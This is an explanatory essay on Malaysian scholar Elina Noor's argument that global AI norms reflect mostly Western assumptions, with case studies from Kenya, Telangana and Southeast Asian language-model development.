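# Elina Noor on Non-Western and Global Majority Perspectives in Global AI Norms

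## Elina Noor and her argument in outline

Elina Noor is a Malaysian policy scholar who writes about technology, security and power in Southeast Asia. In her work on artificial intelligence, she studies the global rules that governments, companies and international bodies propose for it. She argues that a small, mostly Western group of states and firms writes most of those rules, that the principles they present as universal are based on the circumstances of their own societies, and that people elsewhere, who make up most of humanity, should help write the rules. She also criticises Southeast Asian governments, which she says have treated digital technology almost entirely as a source of growth and given little thought to what else they might want from it. Noor wrote several of the main texts with colleagues, and the claims in those texts are theirs as well as hers.

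### Career

Noor came to AI from international law and security studies. She studied law at Oxford and earned master's degrees in public international law at the London School of Economics and in security studies at Georgetown. According to the Carnegie Endowment's profile, *Elina Noor*, she spent most of her career at the Institute of Strategic and International Studies (ISIS) Malaysia, a think tank in Kuala Lumpur, where her last post was director of foreign policy and security studies. She then taught at the Daniel K. Inouye Asia-Pacific Center for Security Studies in Honolulu, became deputy director of the Asia Society Policy Institute's Washington office, and in 2023 joined the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank.

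Noor is now a nonresident scholar in Carnegie's Asia Program. Older biographies call her a senior fellow, as does *Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters*, a membership list issued by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) in June 2026. The list also shows that she currently sits on the board, which advises the UN Secretary-General on arms limitation and disarmament. According to UNODA, board members also serve as trustees of the UN's disarmament research institute. From 2017 to 2019, she belonged to the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, an international group that proposed norms of conduct online, and from 2021 to 2023 she advised the International Committee of the Red Cross on digital threats in armed conflict.

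Noor (2023) describes this path in *New Scholar Spotlight*, which she wrote on joining Carnegie. She began in Kuala Lumpur, researching terrorism when the militant network Jemaah Islamiyah was becoming a regional concern. After September 11, 2001, the American "war on terror" abruptly changed the security priorities of the countries she studied and divided the world into those with the United States and those against it. She later turned to the South China Sea dispute, trade agreements and the norms of state behaviour in cyberspace. She writes that "the exercise, projection, and contestation of power" connects these subjects. Her questions about AI resemble those raised by the war on terror about who decides what the problem is and who has to live with that decision.

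### What AI norms are and who makes them

AI norms are shared expectations about how people should build and use AI. They range from loose ethical principles, such as transparency, to technical standards, treaties and laws. A norm can matter even if it binds no one. For example, an official in a small ministry who has to choose an AI system next month may have only the vendor's policy and a checklist from abroad to go on.

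Companies make norms when they decide what a model will refuse to do or publish principles for its use, because those decisions apply wherever the product is used. Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization write technical specifications that buyers and regulators can adopt. Groups of states also make norms, through the Global Partnership on AI and, more loosely, through the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. The host of each summit has considerable influence over the agenda. India hosted in February 2026, and Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, consider what the precedent of a Global South host means for later talks.

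Every member state has a vote in the UN General Assembly, but the Assembly's resolutions on AI are not binding. The United States proposed one in 2024, and more than 100 countries co-sponsored it.

National law is the remaining source of norms, and it can have effects well beyond a country's borders. Noor has pointed out that Southeast Asian economies align their legislation with the European Union's data protection regulation because they want to trade. Smaller states can also make norms this way. After Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines banned Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, *What the Grok bans in Southeast Asia tell us about AI governance* (2026), a commentary from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, described the three countries as setting the pace for AI norms globally.

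### Global Majority, Global South and Global North

Noor's recent work takes its vocabulary from *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Anthony, Sharma and Noor 2024), a paper she wrote with two Carnegie colleagues. The paper defines the Global Majority as the communities that make up most of the world's population and have experienced exploitation, racialisation (being sorted and treated as a race) or marginalisation in relation to a Global Minority. This definition draws on Rosemary Campbell-Stephens, who uses the term for people who are Black, Asian, Brown, of dual heritage or indigenous to the Global South, and for those racialised as ethnic minorities.

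The authors apply "Majority" and "Minority" to individuals and communities. They keep the familiar terms "Global South" and "Global North" for states and institutions. The Global South is roughly the poorer, mostly formerly colonised states, and the Global North is the richer, mostly Western ones.

They chose "Majority" because many of the harms they describe come from inequality and imbalances of power, which exist inside rich countries too. A harm common in Africa or Southeast Asia may also fall on marginalised people in Europe or North America. In both cases, others hold power over the system, and the people harmed have little means of raising the alarm or obtaining redress. An indigenous community in Canada therefore belongs to the Global Majority, although Canada is a state of the Global North. The distinction also lets them describe how a government in the Global South can neglect or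 injure Global Majority people within its own borders.

In a 2022 interview, Noor spoke of the "Majority World" or the "Global South", "whichever inadequate term you choose to use", and said that priorities differ between regions and between the countries within them. Before 2024, she addressed the problem by broadening "Global South" to include oppressed people on both sides of the equator, a usage she took from the scholar Chinmayi Arun. The 2024 paper uses a separate term for this broader meaning, which is tidier.

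Noor's use of the word "majority" is ambiguous. Sometimes she means a numerical majority, citing a projection that more than 90 per cent of people will live outside Europe and North America by 2100. The 2024 definition also depends on a history of subordination. The two groups overlap heavily, but a wealthy shareholder in a Chinese technology company fits more easily into the first than the second. Readers have to notice which sense a passage relies on, because numbers support a broadly democratic claim to representation, while a history of subordination supports a claim about justice.

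### How the question developed

Noor was writing about these matters before ChatGPT was released. In a January 2021 essay for AsiaGlobal Online, a University of Hong Kong journal, she asked what was missing from Southeast Asia's debate about technology. Governments and businesses were discussing jobs, data transfers and how to bring small firms online. Noor thought these questions were important but narrow. She also asked who holds power over the technology, whether the data and tools fit local circumstances and include minority and indigenous communities, and whether states could still choose their suppliers freely once several foreign powers had built their infrastructure. She argued, as she has since, that if most people will live in the Global South, the rules and legal frameworks for technology ought to reflect their perspectives and values.

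She also made this claim in *Between the Binary*, a limited podcast series that she hosted for the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada while she was at the Asia Society. The title refers to societies on either side of the North–South divide or straddling it, to the ones and zeros of computer code, and to countries caught in the middle of a technological rupture. The foundation's description of the series contains the 2021 argument almost unchanged and adds that people in Asia and Africa should be able to determine how technology affects their lives. Her guests came from several continents. In the episode *Moliehi Makumane on Looking at Technology in a Development Setting*, a former cyber diplomat discussed South Africa's digital priorities and the difficulties of cooperation between countries of the South. The series also looked for common ground with the Global North and did not aim for separate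 rules for each half of the world.

By September 2022, Noor's emphasis had moved from missing topics to the framing of the debate. In Carnegie Council's *Ethics, Digital Technologies, & AI* (2022), a podcast interview with Anja Kaspersen, she said that she did not see the politics of technology as a choice between two powers and had begun to question the frame in which she and her colleagues found themselves. She credited African, Indian and increasingly Latin American scholars with helping her do so. She said the pandemic lockdowns and the murder of George Floyd had led her to think harder about imbalances of power, first in the United States and then in the world, and about what it means for a region to be a market for technology but seldom a producer of it at scale. She also asked policymakers in her own region why they were digitalising at all. She thought a purely economic answer was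 at best a halfway stage, since the purpose should be to develop human potential and reduce social inequity.

The Carnegie papers developed these questions into a more detailed case. The 2024 paper with Aubra Anthony and Lakshmee Sharma examines the principles described as universal in international AI governance, and *Speaking in Code* (2025), written with Binya Kanitroj, discusses language models made for Southeast Asia. In *AI Competition in Southeast Asia*, an April 2025 commentary for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), Noor became more suspicious of inclusion, which most participants in the debate treat as plainly good. "To be included assumes there is an existing framework or agenda", she wrote, and she asked what that framework looks like and what those who join it give up.

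### Data extraction and colonial rule

Noor repeatedly compares today's technology industry to colonial government, and the comparison has become more specific over the years. In 2021 she presented it as a charge made by others, writing that data extraction, "the charge goes", is the new colonialism. In the 2022 interview she mentioned the decolonisation of technology in passing, and Kaspersen asked whether the phrase assumed that technology extends colonial thinking. Noor said it was perhaps a Freudian slip, then defended it. She said that power lies in Silicon Valley, increasingly in Shenzhen, and in the capitals of major powers, but that much of it comes from data gathered in Asia, Africa and Latin America, whose countries also supply the markets. She likened this to colonial censuses, which gathered information in one place to strengthen power in another, and called it "colonialism in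 a sense".

Noor made the comparison most fully in *Southeast Asia's digital future should be more than replicas of the past*, published in the South China Morning Post in early 2024. She writes that colonial administrators ran censuses and drew maps for policymakers in distant capitals. Accounts based on these data reduced colonial subjects to stereotypes, which eased conquest and, later, policies of divide and rule. The categories remained in use after the empires ended. In Malaysia, for example, the state usually recognises a child of a mixed marriage under only one ethnicity, which erases part of the child's heritage for administrative convenience. Noor sees digital parallels in geo-tagging, biometric surveillance and software that recognises behaviour. Her underlying point is that data are never neutral, because they depend on who produces them and passes them on.

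In a June 2025 column (Taipei Times, 2025), Noor makes a different, causal claim. Colonial administrators in Indonesia often read their own understanding into the Javanese chronicles they translated, and many biased British and European observations of the region came to be accepted as valid history. Noor argues that AI models could entrench this bias further if they learn from such texts. The colonial record is therefore potential training data for AI as well as a precedent for it. Researchers could test the claim by, for instance, comparing a model's answers about Javanese history with the colonial sources and the work of modern historians.

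Noor has since extended the comparison to physical things. Her 2025 commentary calls AI systems profoundly extractive because they consume largely unseen labour, energy and water along with scraped data. In a later paper, *Subsea Communication Cables*, Noor (2025) recalls that Southeast Asia was central to connecting the world once before, and lost its agency, independence and sovereignty as a result.

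The comparison with colonialism seems strongest on classification, where an outside authority decides which categories exist and people then have to live with them. It is weaker on coercion, because colonial governments ruled by force, while Southeast Asian governments and consumers have mostly welcomed foreign technology. Noor herself describes the region's "hunger" for it. She has a partial reply in the 2021 essay, where she notes that most smaller states cannot afford home-grown alternatives, so a willing buyer may still have had little choice. She also uses "colonial" to describe more than Western power. In the same essay, she warns of exploitation between countries of the South through exported surveillance technology, and of the reach of Chinese companies across satellites, networks and cables.

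### The argument in four steps

A reader can reject the colonial comparison and still accept the main argument, which runs as follows.

1. A small number of companies and states, most of them in the Global North, produce the leading AI systems and write most of the rules for them.
2. The rules therefore carry assumptions from their authors' own societies, even when the authors present them as universal.
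3. Where circumstances differ, those assumptions fail. People cannot put the rule into practice, or a system that satisfies it does harm anyway.
4. The people who live with the results should therefore help to set the rules.

Concentration tends to lead to local assumptions, but it does not always do so. Authors can consult widely, and some principles may apply well across societies. Noor accepts this, and in the 2022 interview she named doing no harm through technology, and having agency in its design and use, among the ethical baselines that people share across societies. She is concerned with how people interpret a principle in a particular place, and she objects to the habit of assuming that one society's interpretation will serve for all. China's rise as a producer of AI changes this less than it might appear to, since a second centre of production brings its own assumptions.

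The last step is about what ought to happen, so evidence about failed rules can't establish it without a further premise. Noor's work contains two. The 2021 essay and the podcast appeal to fairness, on the grounds that people whose lives a technology will change should have a say in its governance. Anthony and colleagues rely more on results, arguing that trust in AI falters when the perspectives of most of the world are missing from its design and rules. If a well-informed committee in Brussels or Washington drafted rules that worked everywhere, the argument from results would provide little basis for objecting, but the argument from fairness would still apply because the people affected would have had no part in the decision.

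This is also why "help to set" in the fourth step means more than inclusion. On Noor's account, a government gains rather little from a seat at a negotiation if others have already fixed the agenda, or if it uses the seat only to ask for investment. She criticizes Southeast Asia's own governments on this second point, arguing that they need to know what they want from the technology before they can write rules for it.

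## Why she says universal AI principles are not universal

Noor argues that rules carry their writers' assumptions and fail where those assumptions do not hold. She and her co-writers defend this claim most fully in a 2024 Carnegie paper. Anthony and colleagues object to what the people who write AI principles assume about the lives of those who will use the technology, not to words such as "trustworthy" or "human-centered". They group the resulting harms under three themes: consumers versus producers, technical versus sociotechnical framings, and principle versus practice.

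### Consumers and producers

In 2022 North America had less than 8 per cent of the world's people but earned almost 40 per cent of its AI revenue. Most other countries are customers for the technology. Anthony and colleagues think this matters because building a model involves decisions that look technical but depend on values. For example, the developers of a model that predicts whether a patient has tuberculosis can tune it to raise fewer false alarms or to miss fewer real cases, but past a certain point they cannot do both. A team that assumes a well-equipped hospital, where a second test costs little, may accept many false alarms. In a district where a second test means a day's travel and a day's lost wages, the same tuning leads healthy people to make trips they cannot afford.

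A customer who spots the problem has trouble reporting it. Multinationals usually keep their policy and responsible-AI teams at headquarters, often in the United States, and staff their regional offices for sales and operations. A complaint about a faulty decision therefore goes to someone who has no power to investigate it. Governments are also constrained, because a ministry that regulates a large foreign company firmly may lose the investment it is trying to attract.

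In one of the paper's examples, the developers and patients lived in the same country. An algorithm that informed health-care decisions in the United States cut the number of Black patients it identified for necessary care by more than half. This fits the paper's view that harm depends more on power than on region, but it also means that moving AI production to Jakarta or Nairobi would not be enough to prevent such harm.

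### Counting who writes the rules

Anthony and colleagues argue that rule-making is skewed as well, citing a 2020 count in which 58 per cent of 214 initiatives on AI ethics, governance and social good came from Europe and North America. The count comes from The Future Society's *Areas for Future Action in Responsible AI* (2020), which includes a catalogue the non-profit compiled for the Global Partnership on AI. Only 1.4 per cent of the entries came from Africa. The Carnegie paper leaves out a figure from the catalogue that supports its point better. Only five of the 179 entries on ethics and governance came from emerging and developing economies other than China. The other 14 initiatives from these countries were applied projects for social good.

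The compilers warned that the list was lopsided. They started from existing inventories, had a few days to update the list, and thought their own backgrounds and languages had probably affected which regions looked empty. They named South-East Asia as one of the gaps. Newer counts have the same weakness. *Voices in the Loop* (2026), a map of 131 projects that involve the public in AI, places 49.6 per cent of them in North America and Europe, but notes that public registers there make projects easier to find.

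The 58 per cent figure no longer describes the present. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries on their activity between November 2023 and September 2025. (Anthony was one of the project's outside advisers.) It found 306 new cases since the first edition, 203 of them in the Global South. A case is one country newly covering one topic, such as children's rights, in a national framework. The two counts measure different things, since the index covers only national governments and the South has more of those. Still, the South is now writing rules, though they tend to be less binding. About 78 per cent of Southern cases are non-binding, against 42 per cent in the North.

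Binding international rules still come from a narrower group. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its 2024 treaty on AI, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Gomez et al., 2026). Five were Latin American, and none came from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. By July 2025, none of the Latin American states had signed it, according to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026).

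### Technical and sociotechnical

A system can work exactly as its designers intended and still harm a society they did not have in mind. Anthony and colleagues call AI sociotechnical because it and society shape each other, and they think rule-makers pay too much attention to the technical side. Their clearest example is ride-hailing. Uber designed its matching algorithm for individuals in the Global North who wanted to top up their earnings during a recession, then took it to countries where taxi driving was already an established informal trade with strong union networks. Because the software dealt with each driver separately, drivers found it harder to organise, bargain together and complain about decisions that were not explained to them. Anthony and colleagues acknowledge that platforms have also brought drivers regular work and a steadier income. But the drivers' losses came from the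 designers' assumptions about who the workers would be, rather than from a bug or a biased dataset, so testing the software's accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

The paper calls the wider phenomenon sociotechnical supremacy, as distinct from technological supremacy, the familiar idea that the country with the best technology outpaces its rivals. Sociotechnical supremacy is the power leading producers gain when their values, biases and worldviews spread abroad in their models and datasets and become the starting point for what others build next. For example, in 2023 image generators produced older men in turbans when asked for an "Indian person", and mostly white women in front of a flag when asked for an American.

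This is weaker evidence than the taxis. It shows that the training data were lopsided, and the Americans were caricatured too. But supremacy is a claim about influence. It needs evidence that people who use these systems come to adopt the assumptions in them, which Anthony and colleagues don't offer.

### Principle and practice: the Kenyan cattle

International guidelines often include explainability, the principle that people should be able to find out why an AI system reached its result. Anthony and colleagues argue that ideals like explainability and openness presuppose a degree of access and agency that many people do not have, and that openness also raises questions about who profits from shared data. Their main case concerns cattle herders in Kenya.

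An example comes from Effoduh (2024), *A Global South Perspective on Explainable AI*, an article based on doctoral fieldwork in sub-Saharan Africa. Dairy farmers in Kiambu County photographed their cows and, with help from technical operators, uploaded the pictures to a mobile platform. Image-recognition software returned a diagnosis and suggested treatment. Some herders kept Boran and Sahiwal cattle, small, lean animals that walk long distances to graze and need less feed. The software regularly labelled these cattle undernourished. The optimal-weight template displayed on the platform resembled a Holstein, Angus or Hereford, which are larger breeds bred for meat or milk.

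If the developers could trace each diagnosis back to body weight and see how heavily the model relied on it, the model would count as explainable in the usual technical sense. But this would not help the herder decide whether to buy extra feed. The herder needs a plainer explanation, such as that the model learned what a healthy cow looks like from Holsteins. Nobody in Kiambu could provide one. The operators did not know how the software worked, and the herders had no way to question its makers or tell them about the breed.

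Effoduh's account is more cautious than the Carnegie paper's. Anthony and colleagues write that the model was designed in the United States and trained on Western breeds. Effoduh infers the training data from the template, writes that unrepresentative data "may be partly responsible", and does not give this app's country of origin. Effoduh also writes that the herders suspected the mismatch but could not confirm it, while the Carnegie version describes them as unaware of it. Some of the treatment advice may have been sound. The account is based on the herders' complaints and includes no veterinary check or error rate.

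The most likely cause is biased data, and better data might fix that part of the problem. Tanzania took a similar approach to road maintenance. Algorithms trained on smooth American and European roads didn't help it set priorities, so the government worked with researchers to label local data and train a new model.

The case is weaker evidence that explainability itself is a faulty principle. Effoduh notes that under the version from the OECD, a group of mostly rich states, people should be told enough to challenge outcomes. The herders could not, so the app fell short of the principle. The case does count against a narrow reading in which an explanation for engineers is enough. Effoduh would keep the principle but change who delivers the explanation. At a women's health organisation in Tanzania, staff learned from the developers of an ultrasound system how it worked, then explained its readings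 to patients in Swahili, including how the system might be wrong.

### Food cards in Telangana

The Indian case is larger and better documented, and it fits the theory less well. Anthony and colleagues write that an algorithm for detecting welfare fraud removed 1.9 million claimants, and that officials reanalysed a sample of 200,000 and found that about 15,000 had wrongly lost their benefits. The figures come from an Al Jazeera investigation, available in full as the Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024).

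The system, Samagra Vedika, combines records about residents of the state of Telangana from as many as 30 government databases. Names and addresses vary across databases, so the software estimates which entries belong to the same person. If a match suggests that someone in a household owns a car, the system flags the household as ineligible for subsidised food. It wrongly matched Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali, and officials rejected his wife Bismillah Bee's application for subsidised rice.

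Food cards go to households, so more people lost food than the number of cancelled cards suggests. Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million cards between 2014 and 2019, but Samagra Vedika cannot have caused the cancellations before 2016, when it entered the food scheme as a pilot. In April 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered the state to check the cancelled cards in the field. The state received 491,899 applications, had processed 205,734 by July and approved 15,471, or 7.5 per cent. Nobody can safely apply that rate to all the cancelled cards, because the processed applications were not a random sample. Families who applied probably had better claims than average, which would push the rate up. But families without help may never have applied, and in Bismillah Bee's case officials admitted the mistaken match and then refused her on grounds of income, wrongly, according to the reporters.

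The problem began with faulty matching, but much of the harm came from how officials used the results. They could overrule the system if they gave reasons and evidence, yet they often accepted its results over claimants' documents. The state cancelled cards without notice and left families to prove their eligibility. David Nolan, a researcher at Amnesty International, told the reporters that a government that has paid for such a system also has a financial incentive to tolerate wrongful exclusions, because it must find enough fraud to justify the cost. The tuberculosis example raised the same problem, and here the state chooses the setting.

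The authorities had warnings. The Supreme Court said the state should have taken more care before cancelling ration cards, according to The News Minute's *Should be cautious SC pulls Telangana over 19 lakh cancelled ration cards* (a lakh is 100,000). Tapasya, Sambhav and Joshi (2024), summarising their own investigation in *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in Telangana*, write that the government knew of the errors and did not fix them. Two days after their investigation came out, South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) reported that the state was using the system again. Other Indian states have had similar failures. Rebelo (2025), in *How to hold algorithms accountable in India*, describes a database in Haryana that marked living people as dead.

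None of this required a foreign model. The contractor, Posidex Technologies, first built Samagra Vedika for the Hyderabad police, and it runs on Indian records. The case therefore supports the claim that harm depends on who holds power, but offers little support for the claim that Western assumptions cause it. It also does not discredit the universal principle of transparency, which in its ordinary international sense would have helped the claimants a good deal. When the reporters asked for the source code, the state refused because the company had "rights over" it. In Amnesty International's *New technologies in automated social protection systems can threaten human rights* (2024), Nolan calls such systems opaque and describes a regulatory vacuum around them.

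The case best supports Anthony and colleagues' point about how hard it can be to use a right. Bismillah Bee could object to the decision, but she needed a non-profit to help her trace the car's real owner, and her fight went as far as the Supreme Court. She was still waiting in January 2024. Anyone who writes a right of appeal into a set of principles assumes that people have time, documents and an official who will believe them.

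### What the neighbours may know

Noor raised a different difficulty in the 2022 Carnegie Council interview, two years before the Carnegie paper. She said that many Southeast Asian countries were borrowing ready-made ethical principles, and that finding local words for them was only part of the problem. Her main example is privacy. In some communities, people keep track of what their neighbours are doing because they feel responsible for their well-being. Someone who values individual privacy may find this intrusive, but the neighbours see it as care. She also asked how to translate "accountability" or "transparency" into a local dialect in Indonesia whose speakers do not have the concept as international bodies use it.

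People who freely share news of an illness with their neighbours may still object when a ministry or an app collects it. They know their neighbours in return and can expect help from them, but not from whoever runs a database. A communal idea of privacy could even require stricter limits on outsiders than an individual consent form does, since the form lets one person sign away information about a whole family. Noor does not take the point this far, and she names no community and quotes none of the words in question. Comparing translated AI guidelines could test her claims.

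Noor thinks people share some ethical baselines, including doing no harm and having agency. Anthony and colleagues make a similar argument using an analogy with road safety. Cars everywhere need brakes and roads need rules, but each country enforces its rules differently, and a moment that would terrify a visitor in Hanoi or Addis Ababa may not trouble local drivers. They draw from this "lessons in global relativism", an unfortunate label for a shared aim with local rules. The analogy is also awkward because people can get used to a danger without being any safer from it, so someone has to decide which differences are sensible adaptations and which are unaddressed risks.

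### Have states already agreed?

If people share the baselines, perhaps the principles are universal and only their application goes wrong. Much supports this view. UNESCO, which has 194 member states, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021. Okolo and Raji report that Latin American and Caribbean governments adopted all ten of its principles in their 2023 Santiago Declaration, and that the 2024 guide from ASEAN, Southeast Asia's intergovernmental body, has seven principles similar to the OECD's. It would be condescending to assume that these governments did not mean what they wrote. *At the Tensions of South and North* (Png, 2022), which otherwise criticises Northern dominance, cites historical work showing that Southern states have been a neglected source of global norms. Calling the shared principles Western may therefore overlook non-Western contributions to them. The newest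 data also suggest that the problem is application. Adams and colleagues found evidence of implementation in 55 per cent of cases with an active framework, and in 45 per cent in the Global South.

Anthony and colleagues would accept part of this. They see much to gain from the OECD's and UNESCO's work, but complain that we still know little about what people outside the Global North need before they can trust AI. Their account of dependence suggests a further reply, that a government that needs foreign technology and investment has reasons to sign whatever agreement it is offered. Vilas Dhar, who heads a philanthropic foundation, similarly attributes the South's non-binding rules to a lack of bargaining power in a foreword to the 2026 index, since governments there must regulate technology that they depend on and cannot yet replace.

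Drafters who start from their own circumstances produce slightly different documents. The African Union's 2024 strategy shares some language with the EU's AI Act, but Okolo and Raji note that it has separate categories for environmental risks and for risks to African values. The strategy also draws on Ubuntu, the idea that people are who they are through other people.

However, the reply gives little support for its most important point. Showing that a principle is at fault requires quoting it and showing that obeying it does harm. Anthony and colleagues do not do this with any clause from UNESCO or the OECD. Their two best cases cannot show it either, because the people who ran the cattle app and Samagra Vedika did not follow the principles concerned. The cattle case does show, more modestly, that application can fail for reasons even a diligent local official could not fix, as when only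 a model's distant makers can explain it.

### Local values as an excuse

The other objection comes from Southeast Asia's own history. In the 1990s Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Mahathir Mohamad of Malaysia argued that Asian societies put order and community before individual rights. Critics, including the economist Amartya Sen, answered that Asia has no single set of values and that authoritarian governments were using the idea of "Asian values" to justify themselves. Such a government could use Noor's remarks on privacy to defend keeping a file on every resident, by presenting it as an extension of neighbours watching over one another. Governments do misuse AI. Adams and colleagues found credible evidence that governments in 35 of 135 countries were using AI systems with unacceptable risks.

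Noor's texts contain a fair answer to the concern that governments can abuse appeals to local values. She speaks of communities and criticises governments for overlooking them. In the 2022 interview, she said that the region's policymakers seldom think about minority languages or how indigenous peoples view data, and described mistrust between indigenous communities and their states. A community that refuses to hand over its language data is using local values against the state. Png also relays a warning against uncritical appeals to sovereignty. Governments can abuse the language of universal principles too. For example, the head of Telangana's IT department defended Samagra Vedika as "a transparent and accountable method" of identifying beneficiaries.

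Noor is less clear about who may speak for a community. She wants Southeast Asian principles heard at the United Nations, where governments do most of the speaking, and she describes ASEAN as ideologically "agnostic" about the democracies, monarchy and communist governments among its members. People within a community can also disagree. For example, a young woman who wants to hide a pregnancy from her neighbours may need individual privacy most in places where care is most communal. Noor's baseline of agency could settle such conflicts if it meant that people could refuse a system that watches them, whatever a minister or village elder says about shared values. But she does not say whether agency belongs to the person or to the community, which is largely what the dispute over "Asian values" was about.

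## What Southeast Asia's priorities, values and languages would add

Noor wants Southeast Asians to help write the rules for AI, but when she studied the region's own AI policies in 2022, she found plenty of enthusiasm for the technology and little thought about its purpose.

### Growth and what it leaves out

*Raising Standards* (Noor and Manantan, 2022) surveys data and AI policy in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam for the Asia Society. Noor and Mark Bryan Manantan, who works on cybersecurity at the Pacific Forum in Honolulu, spent a year on the project, reading laws and national strategies and consulting people with a stake in them. They wrote one chapter on data and one on AI for each country. They asked which policies existed, how the technology had affected the economy and society, and what kept these countries from contributing more to international standards.

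Growth was the main aim almost everywhere, even in discussions of data protection and ethics. Indonesia was a partial exception. Its communications ministry called personal data a "high value asset/commodity", but in the same annual report also treated it as a matter of human rights under the constitution.

In the 2022 Carnegie Council interview, Noor called the missing part the "social justice" aspect of technology, for want of a better term. She meant whether policy accounts for the region's many languages, ethnic groups and cultures, and whether it reduces existing inequalities. Government campaigns for digital inclusion try to reach women, children, older people and disabled people, but according to Noor and Manantan, these campaigns often overlook indigenous peoples. They add that hardly anyone outside civil society asks whether indigenous peoples want to take part at all. For some of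 these peoples, a good use of technology might protect a traditional way of life while relying on as little digital data as possible, which a ministry that counts new users and online sales would record as a failure.

Growth and fairness can also go together. In an Indonesian survey that Noor and Manantan cite, 54 per cent of microbusinesses owned by women sold products online, compared with 39 per cent of those owned by men. For these women, a policy that promotes e-commerce may do more than an ethics guideline. But they need internet access first, and Indonesians from poor families were three times less likely to have it than those from prosperous ones. A growth policy can reduce one inequality and leave another in place, so someone still has to check who gains from it.

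### Standards at home and abroad

Noor explained in the interview that the report's title has a double meaning. She wants governments to raise standards at home and to raise, or put forward, Southeast Asian standards at the United Nations and other rule-making bodies. The second task depends on the first. All five countries borrowed rules and vocabulary, and Noor and Manantan do not think this is always bad, but a government that has only adapted foreign terms has little of its own to propose abroad.

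Southeast Asian governments have also been absent from the bodies that set technical standards. When the report came out, the last person from Southeast Asia elected as a principal officer of the International Organization for Standardization was a Singaporean who served as president in 1997–98. Noor and Manantan blame a lack of expertise and money, made worse by competing priorities in government, so the region is partly responsible for its own absence.

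Noor and Kanitroj's policy proposals rest on five principles: agency, care, equity, inclusion and reliability. Most of these would fit in an OECD or UNESCO document. Their suggestion that governments consider community data alongside individual data is more distinctive. Data protection law generally covers information about an identifiable person, who can consent to its use. But a language belongs to everyone who speaks it, so no single speaker can consent for the rest. In *Speaking in Code*, they suggest two ways for a group to hold rights over such data. In a data trust, trustees exercise the rights on the members' behalf. In a data cooperative, members pool their data and set the terms for its use, including any price.

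### When communities decline

Noor said in the interview that some indigenous communities in the Pacific and North America, when asked for their languages, had answered, in effect, "Thanks but no thanks." They regard language as sacred and have little trust in the governments that now rule them. Anthony and colleagues add an economic reason. The technology industry often expects communities to donate, as a public good, data that took generations to compile, without offering them adequate payment or ownership. They quote the African scholars Chijioke Okorie and Vukosi Marivate: "People always recommend the sharing of property when such property is not theirs."

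A dataset can also misrepresent the people it comes from. Noor and Kanitroj point out that indigenous communities may have no words for greenhouse gas emissions, so people who collect climate data in their languages have to coin some. The new words bring in outside explanations, which a model may then present as the community's own view.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has shown that a community can refuse outsiders' terms without giving up the technology. It built its own speech recognition from recordings of Māori speech contributed by volunteers. It regards itself as the guardian of the recordings, not their owner, and its licence is named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori principle of guardianship. The licence reserves the data for projects that respect Māori values and pass the benefits back to Māori people.

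Such a licence works best for material that the community still holds, and does much less for text on the public web, which a company can copy without asking. Copyright owners have more control over such text. Anthony and colleagues describe how Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, hoped to use a collection of biblical texts in more than 300 languages. Anyone could read the texts online, but the Jehovah's Witnesses organisation in the United States held the copyright, and Masakhane ran into restrictions when it sought formal access. A foreign publisher could withhold text in African languages from African researchers, while the people who speak those languages had no comparable right.

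Refusal also has a drawback, since speakers may end up with tools that handle their language badly. Noor does not recommend it to everyone, but she asks governments to treat it as an option. She also doubts that indigenous data movements elsewhere will transfer neatly to Southeast Asia.

### Thirty-five models and their foundations

Other Southeast Asians have chosen to build language models. Noor and Kanitroj counted 35 large language models (AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to produce and interpret language) that researchers released for the region between 2020 and 2024. Most developers took an existing general model, called a base model, and fine-tuned it, which means they trained it further on a smaller set of local text. Fine-tuning is far cheaper than training a model from scratch.

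A few teams trained models from scratch, but even these models depended partly on English text or on foreign technology companies. AI Singapore, a national programme, trained the first SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network) on text that was 13 per cent Southeast Asian and 64 per cent English, with Chinese and computer code making up the rest. Meta's Llama 2, by comparison, had less than 0.5 per cent Southeast Asian text. Other teams trained PhoGPT in Vietnamese and MaLLaM in Malay. Nvidia and Microsoft provided computing support for MaLLaM.

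Noor and Kanitroj find it paradoxical that the practical way for developers to escape the biases of foreign models is to build on one of them. Until 2022, all the region's models were built on American ones. By 2024, five of the 21 new models were built on Alibaba's Qwen. The wider choice gave developers more bargaining power, but they now had to watch for Chinese political filtering as well as Western assumptions. In her 2025 essay *What It Means to Build Local AI*, Noor concludes that local models could deepen developers' dependence on much larger companies, at least at first.

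Openness reduces this dependence only partly. Meta lets developers download Llama's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, but does not make the training data readily accessible. A team in Jakarta can adapt the model but cannot check what it learned about Indonesia. Anthony and colleagues call it "openwashing" when a company presents a product as open while keeping such restrictions. They add that openness can bring a company business, as with Google's free TensorFlow software, which works especially well with the chips in Google's paid cloud service. Still, a company cannot easily take back weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so an open model leaves developers less exposed than a service its owner can switch off.

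### What SEA-LION runs on now

AI Singapore has since moved to adapting models from several other companies. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) presented one version as a change of supplier, but Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* reports that the programme also built a version on Google's Gemma 3. GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* counts four foundations in all. In May 2026 the programme released a model based on Qwen3.6, and in September it moved to Nvidia's Nemotron 3 for version 4.8.

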